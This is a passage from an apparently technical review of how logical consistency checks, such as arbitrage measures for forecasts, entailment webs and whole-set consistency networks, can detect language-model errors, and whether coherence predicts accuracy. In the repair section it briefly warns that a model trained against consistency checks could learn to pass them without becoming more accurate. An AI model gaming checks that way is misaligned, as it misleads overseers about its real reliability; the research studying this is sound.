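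*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested a different kind of link on a benchmark called DRIFT-Bench. A user adds constraints over four to ten turns, for instance that Bob can't work on Tuesday, and after each turn the model must produce a complete schedule or seating plan. The system keeps a list of the constraints the model has accepted, and a solver checks whether they are compatible with one another and whether the latest plan obeys them. If either check fails, the model gets up to two more attempts.

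After these repairs, 98–100% of the remaining errors were plans that violated the listed constraints even though those constraints were all compatible. Qwen3-8B, for example, made 3,970 such errors and had no cases where the listed constraints conflicted. Kawada calls this satisfiable drift and concludes that models forget their commitments more than they contradict themselves.

This suggests that most errors do contradict the model's other answers. A plan that puts Bob on Tuesday contradicts the commitment that he can't work then. A check would miss this conflict only if it left out the plan, and including the plan would catch almost every remaining error. Incompatible lists should also be rare, because the benchmark generates only constraints that can all hold together, and a model that copies them correctly can't produce an incompatible list.

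Detecting the conflict rarely led to a correct plan. When the plan and list conflicted, Qwen3-8B's repaired plans were correct 4% of the time, and those from the stronger gpt-oss-20b were correct 33% of the time. The feedback identified the conflict but not which constraint the model had broken, so more specific feedback might help.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes DriftBench, a separate benchmark from the similarly named DRIFT-Bench. In DriftBench, a model develops a proposal over several turns, and the paper counts cases where the model can accurately restate the user's constraints while its proposal breaks them. In both benchmarks, the correct information comes from the user. These studies show that models can fail to apply information they can repeat, but they provide less evidence about whether a model's false belief about the world will contradict its true ones.

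### Slips and misconceptions

An error should be isolated when the model has the relevant knowledge but one question misleads it. Hu and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because text so often associates short distances with walking. A model that makes this mistake would almost certainly agree that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

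They also explain how a slip could be confident. In their mathematical model, two associations compete to determine the answer, and the prompt doesn't favour either. The odds of a wrong answer are then at least roughly the ratio of the misleading association's frequency in training to the correct one's. If the misleading association was a hundred times as common, the language model would give the wrong answer about 99% of the time, and fifteen samples would all repeat it about 86% of the time. Under Tan and colleagues' definition, the error would usually be self-consistent, but the model could still correctly answer questions that don't trigger the same association.

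The mathematics shows that such errors are possible under these assumptions, but not that they are common. A capable model often uses the deciding detail in a prompt, which violates the assumption that this detail has no influence.

Some repeated calculation mistakes may also leave the model's other answers unaffected. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined questions about financial reports and attributes 38–53% of the wrong answers on which all of a model's samples agreed to computation, the largest category. A model can miscalculate a total without changing its answers about the figures that went into it, so a question linked to the total by arithmetic could expose the mistake. But the model might repeat the miscalculation in the linked question, a possibility the study didn't test.

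A misconception in the training data should spread to more of the model's other answers, as with the biographer's wrong date, because the model can learn the false consequences along with the false claim. Tan and colleagues mention common misconceptions as one possible cause of self-consistent errors but didn't test this.

An error shared by two companies' models may well reflect a common misconception, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. An error specific to one model is less likely to come from a widespread falsehood, but it may still agree with the model's other answers. For example, a model that confuses the composer with a contemporary who died in 1871 may also give the contemporary's age, birthplace and works. Those answers would be consistent with each other because they describe a real person.

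Even a slip can become a coherent error if the model calculates the composer's age from 1871 instead of recalling that she was 61. A reasoning model seems more likely to do this because it can do the subtraction before it answers.

A tester should prefer linked questions that the model is likely to answer from separate memories. "In what year did she conduct her last premiere?" is a better test than "How many years after her birth did she die?" The second question has a stronger logical link to the death year, but that link also lets the model repeat its mistake.

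In the cross-examination experiments, ChatGPT caught fewer of its own mistakes than of invented falsehoods. This suggests that unprompted errors spread to related answers to some extent, but it doesn't show that all the related answers matched the mistake.

### How much a web could catch

Suppose, for illustration, that each linked question has a 30% chance of exposing a given confident error, independently of the others. The chance that five questions all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a web of five questions would expose about 83% of such errors.

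Now suppose that 40% of confident errors are coherent errors, which no linked question exposes. The web still catches 83% of the others, but this is only 50% of the total. If c is the share of coherent errors, q the chance that one question exposes any other error and n the number of questions, the share caught is

(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

The expression in square brackets approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, but the share caught cannot exceed 1 − c, which here is 60%.

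| Linked questions | No coherent errors | 40% coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 58% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 59.9% |

If 40% of errors are coherent, doubling the web from ten to twenty questions catches fewer than two more errors per hundred. To catch more than 60% of errors, a tester needs information from outside the web, such as a date from a reliable source or a second model that doesn't share the error.

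Assuming independence also overstates how many errors the questions catch. Suppose there are no coherent errors, but each question has a 50% chance of exposing half of the errors and a 10% chance of exposing the rest. The average is still 30%, yet five questions now catch 69% instead of 83%, because the errors that escape the first question are mostly the harder ones. Rewording shows the same diminishing returns in *SAC3*.

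These harder errors also make the share of coherent errors difficult to measure. If five questions each have a 10% chance of exposing an error, all five will miss it 59% of the time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the error was coherent. Researchers would have to keep adding questions until the share of errors caught stopped rising.

The most useful experiment would start with questions whose answers are known and keep only the wrong answers that a model repeats on all fifteen samples. Researchers would then ask linked questions about each one in fresh conversations and count how many errors produced a contradiction. They would need to do the same for right answers to measure false alarms. With 200 such errors, they could estimate the share that a given web of questions exposes to within about seven percentage points.

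## Does coherence predict accuracy?

Coherence could be related to accuracy in three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

- Between models: models with more coherent answers get more answers right. If so, a tester could choose between two models without an answer key.
- Within a model: answers that break links are wrong more often than answers that don't. If so, a tester would know which answers to distrust.
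- Repair: changing a model's answers to make them coherent makes them more accurate.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, if good training makes models both coherent and accurate, more coherent models will tend to be more accurate, but forcing a bad model's answers to be coherent may not make them any more accurate.

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting, where answers are probabilities. Testing whether more coherent forecasts are more accurate requires a measure of how incoherent a set of forecasts is.

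### Putting a price on incoherence

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for whoever accepts it, whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the US presidency. If she treats these as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

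If she never changed her prices, the seller could repeat the trade and make unlimited money from any contradiction, however small. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who adjusts the price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln p₁ − ln p₀ dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. Their arbitrage measure, V, is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For an event P and its opposite, it is

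V = −2 ln( √(F(P) × [1 − F(not P)]) + √([1 − F(P)] × F(not P)) ).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots, √0.20 and √0.30, add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader moves the price of P down to 0.45 and that of its opposite down to 0.55, and earns about one cent whether or not P happens. The researchers set their threshold for a failed check at this level.

The measure gives more weight to contradictions near certainty. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is 0.057, more than five times as large. That seems right, because a 1% chance of the opposite implies odds of 99 to 1 on the event, while 89% implies only about 8 to 1. Fluri and colleagues mostly scored such gaps as equal when they tested GPT-4's forecasts. V also has the same unit for every kind of link, so a tester can add up the results of different checks.

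Paleka and colleagues use a second, "frequentist" measure. They assume that the forecaster estimated each probability by simulating the future a limited number of times, and they calculate how many standard deviations the contradiction is from what the resulting noise would produce.

### Are more coherent forecasters more accurate?

To test the claim across models, they collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a model write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after every tested model's training data ended. GPT-4o then wrote the linked questions, giving 500 sets for each of ten checks. The forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1, most of them both with and without written reasoning. Each model forecast every question separately.

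The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the researchers excluded anyone who did worse than that. The table shows the correlation between V and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

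| Check | What it requires | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal forecasts for equivalent questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P entails Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | F(P and Q) within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | F(P or Q) within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
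| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × [1 − F(Q)] | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probability predicted accuracy best, while negation did not predict it on the news questions. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies negation, paraphrase and ExpEvidence. This strategy satisfies seven of the ten rules in the table and fails only But, Cond and CondCond, which had the three highest correlations on the news questions. Cond, for example, would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. A tester who wants to compare models should therefore prefer checks that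 a cautious model can't pass by hedging.

The researchers caution that part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more coherent and better at forecasting. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. That correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, only slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for this measure of coherence. The frequentist measure correlated more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.85 and 0.66 overall.

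The sample was also small. The paper lists fifteen forecasters and excludes at least one. With fourteen independent forecasters, the 95% interval would be about −0.05 to 0.81 for a correlation of 0.49, and about −0.75 to 0.21 for a correlation of −0.36. But several forecasters used the same model, so they weren't independent. The 0.92 correlation is harder to dismiss as chance, although it is the highest of many.

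Studies of newer forecasters have measured coherence but offer less evidence on whether it predicts accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two checks, one of which compares outcomes such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. But o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on Paleka and colleagues' questions from forecasting sites. The two bitcoin outcomes belong to the same event, so a model that sees them together can easily put them in order. A check that almost every model passes can't help in choosing between them.

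*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that coherence varied considerably among recently released models that forecast stock returns. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when it had to forecast more days or more stocks. The results also suggest that models are more coherent when they reason about several events together, which is another reason to ask about each event separately.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast, then measured its coherence by running the ten checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The training reduced arbitrage violations by 15% overall. Violations of And fell by 75% and violations of Consequence by 67%, but negation violations increased. This fits the idea that learning to forecast makes a model somewhat more coherent, though not on every check.

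### Weighting people by their coherence

Researchers had already used coherence to decide which human forecasters to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people for extra probabilities on related events. They used these to make each person's forecasts coherent, and then to give more weight to people whose original forecasts had been more coherent.

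Suppose Ann gives rain a 0.8 chance and no rain 0.2, while Ben gives 0.5 and 0.7. A simple average puts the chance of rain at 0.65. Ben's two numbers add up to 1.2, so the smallest adjustment lowers each by 0.1, which makes his forecast for rain 0.4. If Ann then gets three times Ben's weight because she needed no adjustment, the pooled forecast is 0.70. (The weights here are only for illustration.)

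Using data from two studies, Karvetski and colleagues found improvements of up to 30% over a simple average. They also used the method to deal with people who say 50% when they mean that they don't know. Such a person passes a negation check, but if she gives 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, her answers are inconsistent because they add up to 150%.

These results support the claim that more coherent forecasters are more accurate, at least among people who answer the same questions. They don't isolate that relationship, because the method also repairs each person's forecasts. The method may also work less well for language models, because several models may share the same error, whereas the most coherent people in a group can be right for different reasons.

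### A measure on which consistent models did worse

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the opposite relation across models. They tested whether a model judges its own output by the same standard it used to write it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and lists the example's attributes, and is later asked whether the example has all of them. They ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and corrected each score for chance agreement.

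They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated known medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The analysis covered 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, such as triage, and controlled for accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. More consistent models repeated these mistakes more often. The coefficient was 1.116, so a model scoring 0.8 for consistency had about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake than one scoring 0.5. With only ten models, the evidence is modest (p = 0.036).

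The result is a warning against choosing a model for its consistency, but it doesn't contradict the forecasting result, because the links are so different. A model can score well on some of these tests by approving whatever it has written, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this habit from real consistency. The relation depends heavily on one test, which checks whether a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. In many of the medical triage mistakes, the model similarly gave roughly the right advice but didn't say when to seek urgent care. A model that readily accepts incomplete reasoning could therefore look consistent and make these mistakes for the same reason.

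The relation disappeared when each model was compared only with itself. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it would make more mistakes on that concept. This is evidence against the claim that consistency predicts accuracy within a model, but it isn't strong, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 and the comparison is between concepts rather than single answers.

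### Which of a model's answers to distrust

Within a single model, coherence predicts accuracy partly as a matter of logic. If the checks are sound, at least half of the answers in failed pairs must be wrong. For a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong, that is at least five times the usual error rate. But a failed check on ten answers guarantees an error rate of only 10%, which is no higher than usual. Checks that link only a few answers are therefore better at identifying likely errors.

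In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors such a warning misses when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They took 200 questions from each of four datasets and altered them in up to ten ways, with three versions of each alteration. The alterations included reordering the options, rewording or translating the question, and adding irrelevant text. They counted an answer as consistent if the agreement between the original and the altered versions was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

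| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |
| Share wrong | 5.8% | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were 8.2 times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones, which is good evidence that coherence predicts accuracy within a model. Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors would remain, because about 90% of all answers were consistent.

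A stricter threshold leaves most consistent errors in place. They made up 7.2% of all observations with a threshold of 0.5 and 5.05% when the researchers required perfect agreement. In 78% of the consistent errors at the 0.8 threshold, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The two models also shared 159 consistent errors, whereas independent mistakes would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind.

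Most of these alterations leave the right answer unchanged, so the 60% applies to rewording and similar changes rather than to entailment webs. A web of new questions might expose some of the 1,213 consistent errors, but this experiment can't show how many. It also counts each question once for each kind of alteration, so the 23,170 observations provide much less evidence than 23,170 different questions would.

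Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose a different way to identify doubtful answers. Before the question, they add a sentence that is on the same topic but doesn't help answer it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect thirty answers with such sentences added and thirty without. Their credibility score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers.

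Averaged over 16 models, this score beat resampling on all six benchmarks tested. The comparison used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, from 0.64 with resampling to 0.72. On SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82. On high-school statistics questions, it reached only 0.60, barely better than chance. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than resampling on every benchmark, perhaps because the models that reworded the questions sometimes changed the questions' meaning.

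These results also support the claim within a single model, since answers that shift with the context are wrong more often. Wu and colleagues explain their method in terms of entailment, but in practice they ask the same question in different contexts. They also found questions, especially in statistics, on which models gave the same wrong answer in every context, and they suggest that misconceptions shared across models are the cause. Like resampling, this method can't expose such stable errors.

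### Does making forecasts coherent improve them?

Paleka and colleagues tested repair with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It works as follows:

1. Take a question and write others that are linked to it.
2. Ask the model for a forecast on each one.
3. Find the coherent forecasts with which a trader could guarantee the largest profit against the model's own.
4. Return the coherent forecast for the original question.

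For two paraphrases with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.555, close to the plain average. The output can still be incoherent. If the initial forecasts are 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for its paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the system returns about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for its paraphrase. Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces such gaps.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions after four rounds. The third column is the average of V across all ten checks, including those the system didn't use.

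| Check used for repair | Failures on that check | Average V, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every version became more coherent on the checks it used. But repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall, and failures on the And check rose from 20% to 65%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks. They also warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. However, the versions that used paraphrases or ExpEvidence improved the Brier score by 5–6%, so the type of link may matter. Combining forecasts for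 equivalent questions could help in the same way as averaging several attempts.

Repair can fail with negation because its mathematical guarantee covers only the total score over all the linked questions. The trader's profit is the amount by which the coherent forecasts beat the unrepaired ones on a logarithmic score, added up over those questions. Since the trader profits whatever happens, one round of repair always improves the total. But ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question. If GPT-4o-mini forecast the negated questions worse than the originals, repair would improve the negated forecasts and make the forecasts for the original questions worse.

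The same thing happens with squared error. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The closest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right, but the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025 because the second forecast was so far off. For links that are sums or orderings, moving to the closest coherent forecasts can never take the set as a whole further from the true probabilities, but it can easily worsen the forecast for the one question the user cares about.

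In the paper's solution, GPT-5.1, with access to a news search, first forecasts a question and several linked ones. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts and the reasoning behind each, and reconciles them into a new probability. The researchers trained the smaller model to match the outcomes of past questions, avoid contradictions, and stay close to the original forecasts, with roughly equal weight on each. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the release of both models.

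| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Closest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model as reconciler | +4.0% | −100% |

The trained reconciler is the best evidence so far that forecasts can become more coherent and more accurate together, but it isn't good evidence that coherence causes the accuracy. The two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts left more than half of the violations, yet it improved accuracy more than twice as much as using the closest coherent forecasts. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the trained reconciler, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evidence the model collected while answering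 the linked questions, which the contradictions gave it a reason to reexamine.

Gains from training a model directly against arbitrage are similarly hard to attribute. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that such training removed incoherence and raised factual accuracy to 0.848, higher than a control model's. But the training also included a term that taught the model the right probabilities for statements and their negations. In a follow-up without the arbitrage penalty, this term alone produced a meaningful share of the gain in coherence on negations. Most of the accuracy gains from internal coherence maximization also came from something other than logical links.

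## Can the links be trusted, and what do they cost?

A consistency check can fail even when every answer is right, because the link between the answers may be wrong. Suppose a composer died in St Petersburg on 28 December 1880 by the calendar then used in Russia. In western Europe the date was 9 January 1881. A model could correctly give 1880 in one answer and 1881 in another, but the answers would fail the check if the link required the years to match.

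### How links go wrong

Forecasting questions have similar problems with dates and standards of evidence. One question about a lost score may close on 1 January 2030 and another on 31 December, or one may require an expert to authenticate the score while the other accepts a newspaper report. Different forecasts for such questions don't conflict.

Ambiguous wording can also break a link. "If she died in Paris, she died in France" is false for someone who died in Paris, Texas. General rules have exceptions too. A model that correctly says a penguin is a bird and cannot fly violates the link "if it is a bird, it can fly".

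An NLI model may classify two statements as contradictory when they are compatible. For example, "Her opera was a failure" and "her opera made her rich" can both be true if the opera failed at its premiere and succeeded in a revival. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) studies pairs like this, which a judge model labels contradictory but an added explanation might reconcile.

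The most harmful faulty link comes from a question generator that shares the tested model's misconception. If both classify whales as fish, the generator may produce the link "if it is a whale, it has gills". The tested model then passes the check with a wrong answer, while a model that classifies whales correctly fails it. Models do share confident mistakes. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where another grading model was confidently wrong.

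| Source of the link | Soundness | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | High if the writer thinks of the exceptions | Only subjects for which someone has written rules |
| A formal template, such as "P" and "not P" | Certain if the wording matches the form | Any subject, but few kinds of link |
| A knowledge graph | Depends on whether the entries are correct and complete | Only facts in the graph |
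| An NLI model infers it | Varies with the clarity of the sentences | Any pair of sentences |
| A model proposes it, and a person or another model verifies it | Depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes | Almost any question |

Templates are the best choice where they fit, but someone still has to word them. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write the negations of sentences. One example in the prompt gives "No school is not hosting an event" as the negation of "A school is hosting an event", but it means that every school is hosting an event. Both sentences can be true, so a link that allows only one of them to be true would be unsound.

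### How often models misjudge entailment

Recent measurements of how often language models misjudge entailment range from 8% to 36%. The low end comes from *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), in which two small Qwen3 models judged statements about mathematics. The better one was wrong 8% of the time and the other 17%.

The high end comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The models disagreed with the majority view of 100 people on 28–36% of pairs. This overstates the error rate for clear links, because at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabelled about 16% of a different set of sentence pairs.

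A tester might hope to remove these mistakes by accepting only links on which several models agree. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 pairs, but they were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth as

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Having the models reason in writing made it slightly worse, at 1.9. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in their main panel, so their ten judges were worth about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models they tested.

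The kind of mistake also matters, because labeling a real entailment "neutral" only loses a link, which makes the web smaller but not unsound, while wrongly labeling a pair a contradiction causes a false alarm. When the small Qwen3 models judged steps of mathematical reasoning, most of their mistakes, measured against GPT-4.1's labels, were wrong "neutral" labels. *Beyond Questions* (2026) attributes most "neutral" verdicts in its tests to limits of the benchmark, such as strict treatment of equivalent expressions. But on the 51 pairs that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were false contradictions, although contradiction was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

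Discarding an ambiguous link is probably better than having a model judge it. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), models judged accuracy rather than entailment. With a basic prompt, they were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous items, which produced 359 of the 406 errors. Adding long examples to the prompt raised accuracy on ambiguous items to 66.3%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.6% on items with near agreement.

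A solver can also allow for doubt about the links. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, had a program choose between two candidates for an unstated part of an argument. In one illustration, an NLI model finds one link that supports a statement, with confidence 0.88, and another that contradicts it, with confidence 0.83. Their method averages the results over the possible choices, including no link, because keeping only the more confident link would ignore how close the two are. This raised accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points on five tasks, but mostly by breaking ties. When a tie counted as half right, the gain was 0.5 to 6 points.

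### Why checking pairs is not enough

Even perfect judgments about pairs can miss a contradiction. Take the statements "she died in Paris" (A), "if she died in Paris, she died in France" (if A, then B) and "she did not die in France" (not B). Any two of them can be true together:

- A and "if A, then B" are both true if she died in Paris, France.
- A and "not B" are both true if she died in Paris, Texas, which makes the conditional false.
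- "If A, then B" and "not B" are both true if she died in Vienna.

All three cannot be true, because the first two require B.

The proof by He and colleagues that pairwise checks are insufficient uses a similar pattern. Suppose the composer's opera, symphony and mass each premiered in either Vienna or Prague, and there are three claims, one for each pair of works, that the two premiered in different cities. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three would require a third city.

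Larger groups can hide a contradiction in the same way. For example, suppose ten letters were each sent from Vienna or Prague. Nine claims, each either "same city" or "different city", compare each letter after the first with the one before it, and a tenth compares the last letter with the first. Any nine of these claims can be true together, but all ten can be true only if an even number of them are "different city". A tester who checked every group of nine could therefore still miss a contradiction.

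Checking pairs also produces more false alarms as a set grows. A set of 14 statements has 91 pairs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of compatible pairs as contradictory, and its errors are independent, it will reject 84% of coherent sets of that size.

### Judging the whole set at once

Song and colleagues presented an alternative at ACL 2025, a conference on language processing. Their energy network reads a whole set of statements, in random order, and returns one number, called the energy, which should be low for a consistent set and high for an inconsistent one. They built it on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. For a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I, training minimises

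max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α),

where E is the energy and α is the required gap. If α is 1 and the energies are 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 1.

The researchers also merged sets and trained the network to rank how inconsistent they were. For example, two merged inconsistent sets should have a higher energy than a single inconsistent set, and adding consistent statements to an inconsistent set should lower its energy. They then chose the threshold between "consistent" and "inconsistent" on separate validation data.

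The tests used two new datasets. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about objects in pictures, without the pictures. Its inconsistent sets always include two answers that directly conflict, such as "the desk is brown" and "the desk is pink". Set-SNLI applies logical rules to everyday sentences, and some of its contradictions appear only when three or more sentences are combined. Sets in both datasets average about 3.5 statements, and the tests also merged up to four sets.

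The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising consistent and inconsistent sets. The GPT-4o and o3-mini results are from prompts with five worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| o3-mini, pair by pair | 0.908 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini, whole set | 0.974 | 0.919 |
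| Ordinary classifier, whole set | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| Energy network, whole set | 0.987 | 0.981 |

Every method worked better when it judged whole sets rather than pairs. The pairwise methods rejected too many sets, as expected from the calculation with 91 pairs. The trained pairwise models did best when Song and colleagues let a set pass even if roughly 20–40% of its pairs failed, which abandons the principle that one contradiction proves an error.

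Whole-set judging didn't eliminate false alarms either. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of single consistent sets in Set-SNLI and 71% of the sets made by merging four of them. The energy network wrongly rejected 1% and 4%, respectively.

The energy network outscored the prompted models, but it had the advantage of training on thousands of sets from the same dataset. A network trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, about the same as giving every set the same label. Adding 200 Set-SNLI examples to its training raised the score to 0.727. The prompted models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old now, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

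The network had a clearer advantage in locating errors. It identified exactly the right statements to remove in 92% of Set-LConVQA cases, compared with 78% for the ordinary classifier, 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini.

The most relevant test used GPT-4o's own answers to related questions about cause and effect, such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the number of polar bears. Only 51.1% of the answer sets were consistent. The network detected 54.8% of the inconsistent sets and wrongly rejected 18.1% of the consistent ones. When GPT-4o checked its own answers, those figures were 39.2% and 20.4%. Song and colleagues used a fixed rule to decide which sets were consistent, so a tester with that rule wouldn't need the network. The network is useful only where no such rule exists, and if it did no better there, it would miss almost half of the inconsistent sets.

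### The cost of a large web

Twenty yes-or-no statements require 20 answers from the tested model, but they form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible combinations of true and false. With 100 statements, there are 4,950 pairs.

A solver doesn't have to try every combination of the 20 statements. If a link rules out "A is true and B is false", the solver can discard all 262,144 combinations that include it. But He and colleagues show that finding the largest consistent subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

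Finding the links often costs more than solving them, because each pair may need its own call to a judge model. If the aim is only to find a conflict, a search can avoid most of these calls. He and colleagues use an algorithm called QuickXplain:

1. Split the claims into two halves and ask the judge whether either half contradicts itself.
2. If one does, continue with that half.
3. If neither does, the conflict needs claims from both halves. Keep one half in view while narrowing down the other, then do the reverse.

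For a conflict of k claims among n, the number of calls to the judge grows roughly as k × log n. If one contradictory pair is hidden among 100 claims, any method that asks yes-or-no questions about groups of claims needs at least 13 questions to be sure of finding it. QuickXplain needs somewhat more, but far fewer than the 4,950 needed to check every pair separately. These counts assume a perfect judge, and each call may require the judge to read many claims at once.

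Another option is to check a random sample of pairs. If 10 of the 190 pairs are contradictory, a sample of 40 has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only one pair is contradictory, the chance is 21%. Sampling can therefore show with fewer checks whether a model contradicts itself often, but it is a poor test of any particular answer.

A tester can also divide the 20 statements into four local webs of five. This again gives 40 pairs, but only 32 combinations per web, or 128 in total. The split loses nothing if the webs are unrelated, but it would miss any contradiction between two webs. Grouping statements by person or event should keep most of the useful links.

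Some links are also worth more than others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* measures how informative a link is by how rarely random answers would satisfy it:

information = −log₂(share of true-false combinations that satisfy the link).

"If A, then B" allows three of the four combinations of true and false and carries 0.4 bits of information, while "exactly one of A and B" allows only two and carries 1 bit. Someone guessing at random would fail the implication a quarter of the time and the "exactly one" link half the time, so a tester who can ask only a few questions should prefer "exactly one" links.

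### How many flagged answers are wrong?

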